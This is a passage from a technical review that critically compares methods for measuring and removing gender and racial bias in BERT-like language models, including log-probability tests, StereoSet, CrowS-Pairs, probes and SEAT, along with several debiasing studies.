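Some researchers would keep that general preference in the measure. Delobelle and colleagues cite work on a Dutch model that counts a prior preference for male pronouns as evidence of bias in itself. The correction also doesn't fully remove the preference. In BERT, 88.5% of the job titles in a sample of well-paid county employees were more strongly associated with "he", but so were 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Most of the job titles' association with "he" may therefore have little to do with the jobs.

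Kurita and colleagues compared their score with a word-level cosine test, which used each word's own vector from BERT's top layer rather than a sentence vector. For the log probability version, they replaced the target lists with a few plain terms, such as "he" and "she", scored every attribute word, and divided the difference in scores between the two attribute lists by the standard deviation. An asterisk marks p below 0.01.

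| Test | GloVe, cosine | BERT, cosine | BERT, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| Race, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Gender, career | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Gender, maths and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Gender, science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

Kurita and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes these biases and that their method is more sensitive to them. The effect sizes partly support this, since the log probability score is higher than BERT's cosine score on four of the five tests. The significance results are weaker evidence than they look, because the two methods shuffle different items. On the race test, a cosine score of 1.00 is not significant but a log probability score of 0.89 is. The cosine test shuffles names, and only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. The log probability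 test shuffles attribute words, and the full lists contain 50 of them. A score of 1.00 is about 1.6 standard deviations from zero with ten names, while a score of 0.89 is about 3.1 standard deviations from zero with 50 attribute words.

The scores were also hard to reproduce. When Husse and Spitz repeated three of the tests in 2022, the score for flowers and insects fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and the score for career fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and neither result was significant. The score for race changed little, from 0.89 to 0.91. The word lists explain part of the difference. Following a comment in the original code, Husse and Spitz had turned the attribute nouns into adjectives and dropped those with no adjective form. With the nouns unchanged, flowers and insects scored 0.63 and was significant again. With the full word lists, career rose to 1.00 but flowers and insects fell to 0.09. Rare words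 were another problem because BERT gave some of them probabilities too small for the computer to handle.

The result of 0.09 is a reason not to treat predictions as the true measure of what a model has learned. In the same study, BERT's word vectors and CLS vectors both showed the usual preference for flowers, which the prediction test did not detect.

The predictions also do not help to choose between encoding levels. Over the eight tests, the log probability scores correlate at 0.23 with BERT's sentence-level scores from templates (95% interval about −0.57 to 0.80) and at −0.14 with its word-level scores (about −0.77 to 0.63). The intervals are wide because there are so few tests.

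### Choosing between two sentences

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020, are collections of stereotypes used to test which wording a model assigns a higher probability. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a debiasing method of the same name, uses the gender items from both. Each StereoSet item is a sentence with a gap and three candidate words: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns the stereotypical word a higher probability than the contradictory one, so 50 means no overall preference.

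CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The women were too emotional to lead" and "The men were too emotional to lead." As Delobelle and colleagues describe it, the test adds up the log probabilities of the words that the two sentences share and leaves out "women" and "men", which may differ in frequency for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. According to He and colleagues, the test instead compares the words unique to each sentence, so published scores may not all measure the same thing.

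BERT scores 60.3 on StereoSet and 57.3 on CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 266 gender pairs, so the standard error is about three points, and a model would need to score above 56 to clearly show a preference.

A stereotype score near 50 is even harder to interpret, since random guessing also gives 50. The irrelevant words in StereoSet help to detect such guessing. In the version that He and colleagues built, FairFil, a debiased version of BERT, had an almost perfect stereotype score of 50.9, but it preferred a meaningful word to an irrelevant one only 44.9% of the time, compared with 84.2% for BERT. It had lost much of its ability to predict words.

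The data in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also have faults. A 2021 audit by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, which the Delobelle and He papers both cite, found ambiguous items, unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype and other defects. If the sentences in a pair differ in more than the stereotype, or if neither expresses one, a preference between them is not evidence of bias. The two collections can also give conflicting results. One version of MABEL scored 58.9 on StereoSet, among the worst in its comparison, and 51.5 on CrowS-Pairs, among the best.

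Whole-sentence likelihoods can in principle reveal a bias that no single word carries, so they are useful where WEAT's word lists are not enough. But they do not show what a sentence vector contains, so a claim that a particular vector hides a bias needs evidence from that vector. BERT predicts a missing word from the vector at the blank, not from the CLS vector, so its predictions could be stereotyped even if its CLS vector did not encode the stereotype.

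### Recovering gender with a classifier

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors, without changing the model, to predict a property such as gender. Unlike WEAT, it learns which direction in the vector space predicts that property, so it can find information that WEAT misses.

Suppose each sentence vector has two numbers, and the career-family axis lies along the first. The vectors are (0.1, 0.3) for John, (−0.1, 0.3) for Paul, (0.1, −0.3) for Amy and (−0.1, −0.3) for Katie. Both groups average zero on the first number, so WEAT's effect size d is zero. A probe can still identify gender every time from the sign of the second number. WEAT's result is correct, because the vectors encode gender without linking it to careers.

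Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared how well a probe and CEAT predicted bias in two tasks. In the first, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from almost 400,000 online biographies. They trained some versions on the original data. For others, they removed names and gendered words (scrubbing), or balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation by repeating examples (oversampling) or dropping them (subsampling). They trained each version ten times with different random seeds.

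The probe predicted the person's gender from the CLS vector of the biography. Its score, called compression, is the number of bits needed to send all the gender labels without the vectors, divided by the number needed with the probe. A value of 1 means that the vectors don't help, and 4 means that they reduce the number of bits to a quarter. For CEAT, the study used only the career test, the one test that had detected bias in the pre-trained model.

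The measure of behaviour is based on the gap between men and women in how often the model identifies each occupation correctly. The table shows how strongly that gap correlates with the share of women in the occupation. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues kept each version's vectors fixed and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data.

| Version of RoBERTa | Compression | CEAT | Gap correlation | After retraining the last layer |
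|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.61 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Pre-trained only | 10.12 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, original data | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned, oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned, subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned, scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining the last layer brought it back to 0.70, so most of the improvement had been in that layer. Gender had still been almost as easy to recover with the probe after subsampling as before, which was some warning of this. CEAT did not distinguish between the versions. Across all the runs, compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the gap correlation before retraining and 30% after it, while CEAT accounted for 4% and 5%.

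Even so, recoverable gender is a poor measure of stereotyping, because a biography normally contains "he" or "she" and an accurate representation should preserve that information. The untrained network has random weights and cannot have learned any stereotype, yet its compression of 5.61 is higher than that of the version fine-tuned on the original data. Scrubbing made gender much harder to recover but hardly changed the gap correlation.

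In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left the pre-trained vectors unchanged and trained only a classifier on top of them. The gap correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with the subsampled data, so the classifiers behaved very differently even though they used the same vectors, with the same recoverable gender.

The second task comes closer to testing a stereotype. In coreference resolution, a system works out which person a pronoun refers to, and the WinoBias test checks whether it does better when the answer fits an occupational stereotype. For this task, the probe took the word-level vector of the occupation as input, with the pronouns masked, and predicted whether mostly men or mostly women hold that job. The researchers tested it on occupations that were not in its training data, so it could not rely on memorising them.

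Compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, and CEAT for 25%. Much of the 82% probably reflects the difference between models trained on extra copies of the data with the genders swapped and the other models. The models trained on swapped data had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points.

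The probe also failed on the pre-trained RoBERTa, where the cosine test succeeded. Its compression was 0.96, no better than having no vectors, yet CEAT gave that model its highest score, 0.49. Orgad and colleagues point out that they ran the probe on data from the task and CEAT on unrelated text, which may explain part of the probe's advantage elsewhere. The biography comparison also mixes encoding levels, since the probe used CLS vectors and CEAT uses word vectors, so it does not show that a cosine test on the same CLS vectors would have failed.

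### Behaviour in tasks

If embedding tests measure something that matters, models with higher scores should make less fair predictions when used for a task. Delobelle and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five models (two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to predict occupations from biographies. They then correlated the unfairness of each model's predictions with its scores on a range of bias tests.

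The results are hard to interpret. Most of the correlations were negative, which Delobelle and colleagues say is expected because the biography measure rises with bias. But a WEAT effect size also rises with bias, so a negative correlation would ordinarily mean that models with higher test scores behaved more fairly. Delobelle and colleagues note that Tan and Celis's word-level version of SEAT correlated strongly with the biography results, and CrowS-Pairs less strongly. Yet they conclude that current measures do not correlate with unfair outcomes in tasks.

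Five models are too few to settle the question. With five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and even an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. The models are also closely related, since four of them are versions of BERT. The word-level test's good result is therefore worth following up, but it does not justify preferring that test.

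Comparing cases within one model gives a larger sample. Kurita and colleagues trained a pronoun resolver on BERT's vectors and found that it gave female pronouns an average 13.9% chance of referring to neither of the people named, compared with 11.5% for male pronouns, even though the training data contained slightly more such cases for male pronouns. The resolver was more likely to link a female pronoun to neither person when the text's topic had a male log probability score. This correlation was clearly significant but small, at 0.207, or about 4% of the variation.

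Results from newer models are no clearer. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) proposed BiasLens, a similarity score for concepts, in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*. For a concept such as "food", they train classifiers to separate sentences about it from random text, shift the model's internal state in the direction the classifiers learned, and record which features of that state change. The bias score is the difference between the concept's cosine similarities to two reference concepts. BiasLens therefore still relies on cosine similarity, but it can represent ideas that no single word expresses.

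They compared the score with how two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B classified reviews as positive or negative. The score agreed well with differences in accuracy between reviews that did and did not mention a concept, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.71. On three other fairness measures the agreement varied widely, from 1.00 to −0.94 in Llama alone.

Each correlation is based on six review topics, such as food and service, and the reference concepts were positive and negative sentiment, not social groups. Gao, Wan and colleagues then scored medical concepts and found, for example, that public and private insurance differed in their similarity to surgery in the smaller Gemma. These scores measure associations between concepts, and the review experiment gives little reason to expect them to predict how the model would treat a patient.

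### Low SEAT scores as proof of debiasing

Debiasing studies have often relied on SEAT in the way its creators warned against, by taking a low score as a sign that a bias has gone. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* is an early example. In it, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced Sent-Debias, which removes gender directions from sentence vectors. The method takes sentences containing gendered words from sources such as Wikipedia, film reviews and Reddit, and makes a copy of each with the gender swapped. A principal component analysis of the sentence vectors then yields k directions, v₁ to v_k, that are meant to capture gender. The last step subtracts a vector's component along each direction:

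debiased h = h − [ (h · v₁)v₁ + … + (h · v_k)v_k ]

Debiasing reduced BERT's mean absolute effect size on six SEAT gender tests from 0.354 to 0.256, but the effect did not shrink on every test. The career test with men's and women's names went from 0.477 to −0.096, while the career test with group terms went from 0.108 to −0.437, so a weak stereotype became a stronger association in the opposite direction. When BERT had first been fine-tuned on a question-answering task, debiasing changed the effect size on the science test with group terms from −0.087 to 0.716.

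Separately, Liang and colleagues probably measured character vectors in their ELMo tests, as May and colleagues did with the faulty code. Before debiasing, ELMo scores −0.380 on the career test with names, which matches the figure from that code. Liang and colleagues do repeat May and colleagues' warning about low SEAT scores.

In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) fine-tuned five models so that the vectors in sentences containing stereotyped words, such as occupations, would be at right angles to those of gendered words, with a penalty for altering other information. The token-level version applies this objective only to the stereotyped word, and the sentence-level version to every token in the sentence. Neither version works on a single sentence vector, so the names do not match the distinction between word-level and sentence-level encodings.

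The table covers the versions that changed all layers. It combines 15 results, from the career, maths and science tests on each of the five models. The means come from the published scores.

| | Mean absolute effect size | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.70 | 10 of 15 |
| Token-level debiasing | 0.35 | 4 of 15 |
| Sentence-level debiasing | 0.68 | 8 of 15 |

Token-level debiasing looks far better, but five of the 15 original results were not significant, so a non-significant score afterwards does not show that debiasing worked in those cases. Some of the other gains are reversals. DistilBERT's science score, for example, went from 0.74 to −0.66, which cannot be significant in a one-sided test. Kaneko and Bollegala also used data from the career test to choose the method's settings, so that test is not independent evidence. For RoBERTa and ALBERT, debiasing lowered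 average performance on language tasks by more than ten points.

Their second check gave BERT pairs of sentences in which one mentioned an occupation and the other had a gendered word instead. The right answer is that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. The average probability BERT assigned to that answer rose from 82.3% to 87.8% after token-level debiasing. It still rose to 85.8% when the researchers chose the words for debiasing at random, so over half of the improvement did not depend on targeting gender stereotypes.

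Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, object that Sent-Debias rests on SEAT results that are not statistically significant. In their table, however, the original BERT has significant scores on five of the six gender tests, and only one is significant after debiasing. Successful debiasing would produce this pattern, but so would anything that weakens the test, so the result neither counts against the method nor proves that it works. The table also needs caution because, on the same test, it gives a p-value of 0.63 for a score of 0.72 and 0.002 for a smaller score of 0.54.

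A fairer check would test the change in score directly and include flowers and insects as a control, to show that SEAT still worked on the debiased model. Both debiasing studies report SEAT results only for social biases.

He and colleagues compared debiased versions of BERT mainly on tests other than SEAT. The first two rows of the table give stereotype scores, for which 50 is ideal. The biography and pronoun rows give performance gaps in percentage points, and the inference row shows how often the model correctly judged two sentences to be unrelated in meaning.

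| Measure | BERT | Sent-Debias | Kaneko and Bollegala's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 60.3 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 | 52.3 | 58.0 |
| Biographies, gap between men and women | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| Inference, correct judgements | 87.9% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Pronouns, gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences | 32.8 | 31.0 | 26.1 |

Sent-Debias did well on CrowS-Pairs but left the biography gap almost unchanged. Kaneko and Bollegala's method did slightly worse than plain BERT on CrowS-Pairs but better on both performance gaps. A SEAT score could not have shown either pattern. However, He and colleagues fine-tuned each model before testing it on the tasks. Fine-tuning can reintroduce a bias from the task's data, so an unchanged gap does not prove that the debiasing failed to alter the original vectors.
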